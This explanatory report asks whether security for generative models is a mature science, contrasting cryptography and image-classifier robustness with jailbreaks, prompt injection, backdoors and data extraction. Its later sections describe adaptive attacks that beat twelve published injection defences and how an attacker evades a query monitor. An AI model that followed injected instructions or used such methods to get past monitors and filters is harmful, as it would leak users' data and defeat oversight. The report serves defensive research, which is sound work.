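# Is AI Security for Generative Models a Mature Science or an Open Research Problem?

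## What is AI security for generative models, and what would make it mature?

A generative model is a program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce new text, images, code or actions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are generative models that write by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. AI security for generative models is the study of how attackers can make them break the rules that developers and users set, and how to stop this. It grew out of adversarial machine learning, a field that at first dealt mostly with classifiers, a simpler kind of program.

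A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". An attacker needs to cause only one wrong label, and anybody can check whether the label is wrong. A generative model asked to answer the same message can produce any text, and thousands of different replies would be acceptable. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that this openness leaves researchers without a single well-defined task to protect. They have to work with looser ideas, such as "harmful" output, instead of a wrong label.

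An adversarial attack manipulates a model's inputs, training data or weights to make it break its intended rules. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. No system is secure against everything, so security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a common threat model from research on image classifiers, the attacker wanted to cause a wrong label and could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range.

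### An email assistant and four ways to attack it

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, a language model with access to each person's mailbox and calendar. It can search and summarise mail, send replies and book meetings. A generative model connected to tools in this way is called an agent.

In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce output the developer has prohibited. For example, an employee might get it to write a message impersonating a bank by presenting the request as a scene in a novel or by working up to it over a long conversation. The employee is the attacker, and the harm falls on whoever receives the message.

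In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a stranger emails an employee a paragraph instructing her AI assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software gives the model her request and the emails together. If the model treats the stranger's paragraph as another instruction, it sends the invoices out of the company, even though she has done nothing unusual. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish jailbreaks, which mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, from prompt injections, which harm particular users through leaked data, deleted files or unauthorised emails.

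*Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers have a good defense against SQL injection, which is to fix the command in advance and leave slots that can hold only data. This defense works poorly for language models because they take instructions from ordinary prose and often have to infer the task from the same material that holds the data. For example, an email assistant that ignored every request in the emails it read could not accept a meeting invitation.

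Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the assistant. Developers train models on text from the web and feedback from users, and an attacker who adds material to that data can try to change how the finished model behaves. For example, the material might teach the model to drop its usual caution whenever an email contains a rare phrase. Researchers call this kind of hidden behavior a backdoor.

Training data extraction works in the opposite direction, by getting private data out of the model. If the vendor trained the model on other customers' mail, someone who questions it cleverly enough may get a stranger's phone number or the terms of a contract. The company in the earlier example could have restricted access to the invoices in the mailbox, but restricting access doesn't help once private text has left traces in the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a crude rule, assuming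 that people can induce a model to reveal any private data in its training set.

In all four cases the AI system is the target. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this from AI as a "tool" and AI as a "fool". A criminal who has a model write phishing emails uses it as a tool against other people. The model is a fool when it writes faulty code that a programmer trusts, which creates a security problem without an attacker. The question of whether AI security is mature concerns only attacks on AI systems. These can overlap with tool use, because people often jailbreak a model in order to use it as a tool. In that case, AI security covers the jailbreak but not any fraud that follows.

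### Measuring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. If testers send the assistant 100 emails with planted instructions and it follows the instructions in two of them, the rate is 2%.

Even with a success rate that low, an attacker can succeed by sending more emails. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 2% and 50 emails, that chance is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter may stop the same trick every time and an attacker can learn from failures. Testers therefore have to measure success within *k* attempts directly.

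Someone also has to decide what counts as success. For the stolen invoices this is easy, because the mail log shows whether they went out. For a jailbreak it can be hard, and researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. They also note that a defence that runs the same judge internally and blocks whatever it flags will get a perfect score by construction.

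A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for each possible next piece of text or only the finished answer. The stranger who emails the assistant may have even less access than this, because the reply might go only to the employee.

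Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each, also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They take this convention from cryptography, where it dates to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. It is meant to ensure that an evaluation measures the strength of the defence, since a weak or ignorant attacker makes any defence look good.

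### Five tests of maturity

Researchers have no agreed standard for calling a branch of security mature. The five tests below are this report's own summary of how cryptographers and computer security researchers judge their work.

1. Researchers have defined success and failure, and they agree on the definitions.
2. They have set bounds on the attacker's powers.
3. They have a standard attack that is strong enough for survival to mean something.
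4. Some defences carry a proof, or a long record of surviving attack.
5. Other people can reproduce the methods and put them to use.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a modern cipher, is an example of mature security. It scrambles data with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted it in 2001, and it is now the most widely used cipher of its kind.

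Cryptographers agree on what it would mean to break AES. The attacker must recover the key, or at least tell the cipher's output from random noise, with far less work than trying every key. The 128-bit version has 2¹²⁸ keys, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros. Cryptographers measure an attack by the number of operations it needs, so they can independently compare it with this figure and reach the same answer.

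They also say exactly what the attacker may do. Under the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the cipher except the key, and can have any messages encrypted and see the results. One line of attacks on a weakened AES assumes 2¹⁰⁵ such messages, far more than anyone could ever collect. Because the model allows more than real attackers can do, a cipher that holds up under it has a safety margin against them.

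An attack's failure is informative only if the attack is strong, and cryptography has strong standard attacks. Trying every key is the baseline, and cryptanalysts also apply well-developed techniques to every serious cipher. AES-128 repeats the same scrambling step for ten rounds. The full cipher resists these techniques, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin remains. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on seven rounds, found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that runs 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones. It does not break the full cipher. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) saw no threat to AES in the result and suggested that the model's failure to find anything stronger may matter more.

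AES has no proof of security. The evidence for its security is that very capable people have publicly tried to break it for about twenty-five years and failed. Other parts of cryptography have proofs, usually conditional ones, which show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

How much a security scheme's record of withstanding attacks tells us depends on how hard people tried to break it. HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, in about 60 hours of work, found an attack that halves its effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Anthropic presents this as the review process working as intended, which is fair because nobody had yet deployed HAWK.

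An announcement on 5 December 2026 complicates the comparison with cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They see no immediate threat to the public and report no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms, but they urge a faster move to the post-quantum standards. Those standards replace methods for signatures and key exchange but not ciphers like AES, so AES is probably unaffected, though outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The weaknesses they found had been there all along, so even in cryptography a long record is strong evidence of security but does not guarantee it.

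AES is easy to reproduce and use. The specification is public, so any programmer can write an implementation and check it against published examples, or call one from a library without understanding the mathematics. Implementations can still contain mistakes, and Claude Mythos Preview also found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries. The equivalent question for an AI defence is whether an ordinary company can install it and get the protection that its inventors measured.

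### Objections to the yardstick

Not everyone agrees that security should be judged this way. In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* reviewed a decade of calls for a "science of security" and found no consensus on what the phrase means. Part of their argument supports the tests above. They note that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. The most trustworthy claims are therefore those that have survived determined attempts to refute them.

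Herley and van Oorschot also warn against "crypto-envy", because cryptography's methods suit clean mathematical objects, while much of security deals with untidy software and people. Proofs have a related limit, since they cover a mathematical model of a system, while the attacker faces the system itself. Their example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers recovered small amounts of hidden text from a variant that others had proved secure, because the proof did not cover the different ways real programs report errors. Herley and van Oorschot still value proofs because they narrow doubt to the assumptions. A proof about an AI system should therefore count under the fourth test only as far as its assumptions hold in the working product.

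Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, answered that this way of judging rests on outdated philosophy. The demand for refutation comes from Karl Popper, and philosophers of science have since turned to how explanations gain support from many kinds of evidence, including case studies and natural experiments. On their account, security is already a science, and the useful question is why its methods give unsatisfactory results. They also reject crypto-envy, but their reason is that they think cryptography has nothing special to envy. Their argument would be a serious objection to using the five tests to decide whether security is a science. It is a weaker objection to using them to measure maturity, because a field can follow good scientific method for years and still have no defence that works.

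Rando and colleagues argue that studies of real vulnerabilities can do without artificial limits on the attacker, but that scientific understanding needs narrower, well-defined problems on which researchers can measure progress. They are answering the separate objection that researchers dropped the old limits because they have finally taken on the real problem, where an attacker such as the stranger who emails the assistant can write anything.

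Zhu and colleagues would accept a lower standard. They consider perfect security impossible and argue that making attacks more difficult is sometimes enough. Most locks work this way, and lock-making is a mature trade. But a buyer can find out roughly how long a lock holds and against what tools, and a defence that only makes attacks harder needs a similar measure. Nasr and colleagues think that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer computational security in the cryptographic sense.

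## What did research on image classifiers leave unsolved, and why are generative models harder?

Image classifiers and language models both run on neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic using weights set during training. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel a copy with changes that are hard to see. Researchers had assumed that such small changes would not affect the label. For each correctly labelled image, the team had a program search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice, and it found one for every image they tried. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

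Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the images altered this way also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on entirely separate pictures. Attackers can therefore develop an attack on their own network and use it against one they cannot inspect.

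### Attack and defence as one problem

To compare results, researchers settled on a narrow problem. The usual test pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. Under the 8/255 limit mentioned earlier, the attacker can change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. Within that limit, the attacker tries to maximise the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is.

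The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight that way. PGD leaves the weights alone and calculates which direction of change in each colour value would increase the loss. It moves every value one small step in that direction, brings back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

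*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)) )

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is its correct label, *θ* is the network's weights and *L* is the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓ*L*, gives the direction in which to change each colour value. The step size is *α*, and Π brings the values back into range. With steps of 2/255, a value can reach its limit in four steps, but attackers usually take more because the best direction changes as the image changes.

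Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence around this attack. They wrote attack and defence as a single min-max problem:

min over *θ* of the average, over images, of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change *δ* that increases the loss the most. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the defender does this through adversarial training, which runs PGD on each batch of images and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly.

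If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. But nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so the defence depends on how close PGD gets to it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were very close together, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their network kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and they concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

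### Defences that failed

Other researchers tried to detect altered images instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods and defeated them all. Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about them. When Carlini and Wagner searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone. Against an attacker who knew the detection method, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

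Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors all claimed they would withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences worked by spoiling the gradient, sometimes unintentionally, which stopped the usual attack from finding adversarial examples that still existed. Some defences cleaned each image with a step that has no usable gradient. Since a cleaned image is almost the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as though the cleaning step returned its input unchanged. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, and to 55% for the other.

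Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. One is that an attack without access to the weights works better than an attack with access. Another is that an attack with no limit on how much it can change the pixels still fails on some images, even though an attacker with that freedom can always succeed.

By 2020, researchers knew that they should test a defence with attacks designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen recent defences whose inventors had tried to test them this way. Their attacks were often simple, but they had to tailor each one to the defence.

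Adversarial training has held up much better. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Mądry's method and could not refute the claims its inventors made. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, Mądry's network now scores 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered its score by only a few points. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on the same leaderboard, compared with 0% for a network with no defence.

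### What a proof can cover

A defence that has survived known attacks may still fail against a new one. The main way to rule this out for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The defender adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, has the network label every copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and the vote cannot change by much.

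This reasoning gives an exact guarantee. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result, where

*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In the worst case, the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, and the formula simplifies to *R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). If the noise *σ* is 0.5 and the winning probability *p*₁ is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius *R* is about 0.64.

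That radius measures the total change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a total change of about 1.74, well outside the guarantee. To cover that attack with the same noise, the winning label would need about 99.97% of the votes. More noise would widen the radius but make pictures harder to recognise. The defender also has to run the network many times for each picture and can only estimate the probabilities, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

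A different kind of proof can cover the 8/255 problem directly, but with a large loss of accuracy. RobustBench lists one network for which a proof covers 32.24% of the test images. Under the leaderboard's attacks, the network still labels 32.64% correctly, so the proof and the attacks give almost the same measure of its security. But it labels only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly.

### Where the image problem stands

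The best entry on RobustBench in April 2026 correctly labelled 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 73.71% of pictures under attack. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under attack, but the leaderboard does not list its network. Both networks use adversarial training, with millions of artificial pictures added to the training data.

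Even these scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack can lower them. RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and corrects a score when somebody finds a stronger attack. One network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, but an attack tailored to its design lowered the score to 73.10%. Another network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

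CIFAR-10 is also an easy case. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, researchers usually allow the attacker only half as much change. Even so, the 30 defended networks in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack.

Defended networks also do worse on ordinary pictures. In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* noted that no model yet resisted attack while keeping the best accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel found that the gap remains, with the ten most robust ImageNet networks averaging 77.94% on ordinary pictures, 13 points below the best undefended one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When all 30 defended networks are compared with undefended ones of the same or similar design, the average loss is 8.5 points. The lower accuracy would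 apply to every picture a company processes, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with.

Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. These estimates assume today's methods, so a better training method could change them.

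In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would get only about 90% right on the whole test. The ceiling is 90% because, in about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, which the 8/255 limit was supposed to prevent. Some of the network's recorded errors are therefore faults in the test, but the best network still scores about 16 points below the estimate for people.

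*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for that gap. An image with 3,072 colour values is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The paper estimates that the region an undefended network confidently labels "cat" extends in about 3,060 of those dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so a photograph of a dog almost always has an image nearby that the network labels "cat". Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had far more than real photographs do. This correlation does not establish that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network secure.

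The methods used in research on image classifiers do well on the tests of maturity set out earlier. Researchers agree on what counts as success, set precise limits on the attacker and share a strong standard attack, but they still have not produced a network that reliably withstands it.

### Why language models are harder

Rando and colleagues argued in February 2025 that most of what made progress measurable for image classifiers is missing for language models. They warned that another decade of work may produce little.

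One difficulty with generative models is that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies of jailbreaks therefore checked whether a reply contained certain strings of text. Most later studies use another language model to classify replies, which makes the definition circular, because a reply counts as harmful if that model labels it harmful.

Research on generative models also lacks an agreed limit on what the attacker may do. The 8/255 rule exists because an attack on a classifier counts only if the correct label stays the same, which rules out replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. No such condition applies to jailbreaks, since the developer wants the model to withhold dangerous instructions whatever the user types. Attackers can therefore invent characters, build up a request over many messages, or add long strings of gibberish. Some studies also let the attacker retrain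 the model or remove parts of it. Without a shared limit, researchers cannot compare two defences fairly, and they have trouble excluding trivial successes, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied.

Rando and colleagues argue that these problems are harder to solve for generative models. PGD works on images because a colour value can move from 100 to 101, and the gradient shows whether that helps. Words can't be changed in such small steps. The attacker's goal is also too vague to write as a loss, so attack programs usually aim for a substitute, such as making the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe these searches as close to random, and report that people writing attacks by hand still did better. Better programs could change that, but searching over text would still be difficult.

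The difficulty of automatically finding strong attacks on language models makes work harder for defenders as well as attackers. Adversarial training needs a program that can find something close to the worst attack. Without one, developers mostly train language models against attacks they already know. Proofs of robustness face a similar difficulty, because randomized smoothing guarantees that a model's answer stays the same only within a certain distance of an input, and no simple measure of distance separates a harmless email from a malicious one.

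Finally, they argue that the results are harder to evaluate. Judge models count some harmless replies as successful attacks and can give a perfect score to a defence that contains the same judge. Judge models can also be attacked. An input that makes the tested model produce harmful text may also make the judge label that text harmless, and the testers will then record a failed attack. Replacing the judge with people helps only partly, because someone without training in explosives cannot easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

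Testers must also measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness, since a language model that refused every request would be safe but useless. For a classifier, they can measure accuracy on a fixed set of pictures. Usefulness is harder to measure for a language model because it has no fixed set of tasks.

Tests of generative models are also difficult to repeat. Many of the most widely used models run on their developers' servers, and the developers change them without notice. Developers often respond to a published attack by blocking that particular attack. Researchers who repeat the test a few months later may get a different result and have no way to tell whether the model improved, a filter changed or the first test was wrong.

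These arguments are strongest for jailbreaks. For prompt injections, Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal is often clear and that testers can measure success directly, as with the stolen invoices. But the possible inputs are still unlimited, and the search methods are still poor.

### Four opposing views

Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views. One, mentioned earlier, is that the field has finally taken on the real problem. Besides making their case for narrow problems, they reply that people who cannot solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving a vaguer one. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a defender might succeed in the real setting with methods that the narrow problem does not allow. In the image problem, the defender can only label the picture, but the owner of an email assistant can require a person to approve every message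 to an outside address.

A developer cannot prevent jailbreaks simply by listing what a language model must never write, because a user can split a forbidden request into several innocent questions. Rando and colleagues make this point against the view that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples. On that view, a classifier has the harder task because it must use the label "guacamole" for guacamole but not for cats, while a language model only has to avoid certain content everywhere. Rando and colleagues also compare recent methods that look for signs of harmful behaviour inside a model with the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious of the newer methods, and they support it with studies in which attackers got past some of them. The optimistic view is even weaker for prompt injection, because whether a model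 should forward an invoice depends on whether the user or a stranger asked for it.

Another view is that the field is already making progress, because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true for typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. They are right that one clearly harmful reply shows a model is still breakable, even if testers have no reliable way to judge replies in general. But it doesn't show whether an expert needs a week to break the model or anybody can do it in a minute. And if researchers cannot measure progress reliably, they should be cautious about saying that there has been little of it.

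The last view is that developers can make failures rare enough by surrounding a model with other safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users, but they object that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret, and that this has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. This is a good argument against secrecy but a weaker one against the safeguards themselves, since a company could publish how they work and let outsiders attack them.

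### Defending the system instead of the model

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), a group led by researchers at IBM, make a stronger case for outside safeguards in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They agree that defence research has stalled, and say that ten years of work have produced little beyond additional training. They blame the standard reviewers have applied since Athalye's study, which requires a defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it and can query the model without limit. They think this demands near-perfection from defences while letting attackers skip most of the work of a real intrusion. They point to a study of a phishing detector in use, where the few attackers who tried to fool it blurred, cropped and misspelled things instead of using any published method.

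An ordinary security team would watch for someone who sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures. Eykholt and colleagues tested this idea with a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50. Without the monitor, attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded in all 100 trials. They took an average of about 21 queries when the attacker had the network's weights and 72 when the attacker did not. With the monitor, attackers who had the weights succeeded before detection in only 7 trials, and those without them in 13.

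Eykholt and colleagues then let the attacker send harmless pictures between the steps of the attack. With 35 rounds of harmless pictures each time, the attackers won 25 and 23 trials, and the researchers report that longer gaps let them succeed almost every time. The researchers counter that the extra queries cost time and money, and that the attacker has to guess how far back the monitor looks. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, and the monitor would then have to compare all users with one another.

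The monitor also helps only if the attacker practises on the system it protects. An attacker who has the weights can prepare the attack on his own computer. Eykholt and colleagues say that stolen weights would point to a larger security failure, which is a fair answer for a hospital's private classifier but not for language models whose developers publish the weights. An attack prepared on one network can also work on another, as Szegedy and colleagues found with images, so a stranger might perfect his email on a public model and send it to the company's assistant only once.

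## Do published defences survive attackers who adapt to them?

By 2020, researchers who defended image classifiers usually tried to attack their own work before publishing it. That habit largely disappeared when the field moved to language models. A typical study tested a new defence against a list of jailbreaks or injections that had worked on earlier models, and reported how many got through. This is a static test, because the attacks were chosen before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence being tested.

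Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks in a study released in October 2025 and later presented at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. The fourteen authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and include Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences. Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

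### AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office where the email assistant from the earlier example might work. The agent gets working tools and invented data, such as a mailbox, a calendar, a Slack workspace and a bank account.

Each AgentDojo test case pairs a user task with an injection task. For example, the user asks who is coming to a meeting, and the calendar entry contains planted text instructing the agent to email an outsider. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the email went out, so the test doesn't depend on a judge model. AgentDojo also records utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes.

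The benchmark includes only static attacks. Nasr and colleagues used one of these, a fixed message template, as their baseline. They then ran their own attacks on 80 cases from the benchmark's office, Slack and travel sections, leaving out banking because they thought it less realistic for today's agents.

### The attack loop

All the adaptive attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores each by how close it came to working, and uses the most promising to update the method that produces the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

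The gradient version is closest to the attacks on images. A language model turns each piece of a word into a list of numbers. The attack calculates which change in those numbers would help, then looks for the real piece of text whose numbers are nearest. The method is unreliable because that text may have a quite different effect. It is also slow. A well-known version takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a string of about 20 word pieces. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence.

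In the reinforcement learning version, a second language model writes the attacks. It receives the target's reply and a score after each attempt, and each session lasts five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case and trained the attacking model to produce more attacks like those that scored well. The attacking model had no safety training, and they gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

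The search version evolves the attack text without changing the attacking model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rewrites promising earlier attempts, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. A database keeps the best attempts of several kinds so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. Each search stopped after 800 queries.

The fourth version uses people, who write a text, watch what the agent does and revise it.

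Automatic scores can mislead an attacker too. In one test, a reinforcement learning attacker had to make the model print a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This raised the score without testing the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such successes.

### The twelve defences

The simplest defences only change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting adds markers so that the model can tell trusted text from outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. Against these defences, the static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do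 what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

The 1% figure also overstates Spotlighting's effect, because the model in that test had already been trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

The third prompting defence, RPO, uses wording found with gradients that is meant to stop jailbreaks from getting a model to answer harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

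Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The search raised it to 96%. StruQ teaches a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input that should hold only data. The reinforcement learning attack beat it in every case, usually by imitating the system's own messages. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, also failed every time.

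Nasr and colleagues compare these results with early work on images, where training on attacks computed in advance gave little protection. Mądry's method worked better because it searched for new attacks at every step of training. Developers have since got better results by training language models against stronger attackers.

Four of the defences are filters, separate models that check text and block whatever they judge unsafe. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google product. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search beat PIGuard 71% of the time and each of the other three at least 90%. The texts that got through often looked like office notices about a new policy or a record that needed updating, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot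 of ordinary mail.

The last two defences rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the outside text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Its inventors trained the detector with a min-max method like Mądry's and reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded it by redefining the task instead of openly replacing it. For example, a model asked to judge the sentiment of a message would instead label it as spam or not spam. The redirected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

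MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the outside text. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, such as sending the same email, the outside text must have caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know its design, because some injections happened to succeed only in the first run. When the attacker knew the design, the rate rose to 95%, and the search soon began adding a condition that told the agent to ignore the planted instruction if its job was to summarise.

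The MELON paper's title describes the defence as "provable". The exact wording of the request in MELON's second run is secret, but an attacker only needs to know that it asks for a summary.

The AgentDojo results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the underlying models allow a fairer comparison of the defences that a company can add to an existing model.

| Added defence | User tasks completed (Gemini) | Static attack (Gemini) | Adaptive search (Gemini) | Adaptive search (GPT-5 Mini) |
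|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the adaptive search broke the same undefended model in 75% of cases. Testing a new defence on that model with only the static attack would therefore have produced a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

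PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but Gemini completed only about half as many user tasks with it as with no defence. When the attacker's search succeeded against Gemini, it typically took 46 queries with PIGuard, compared with 13 without it.

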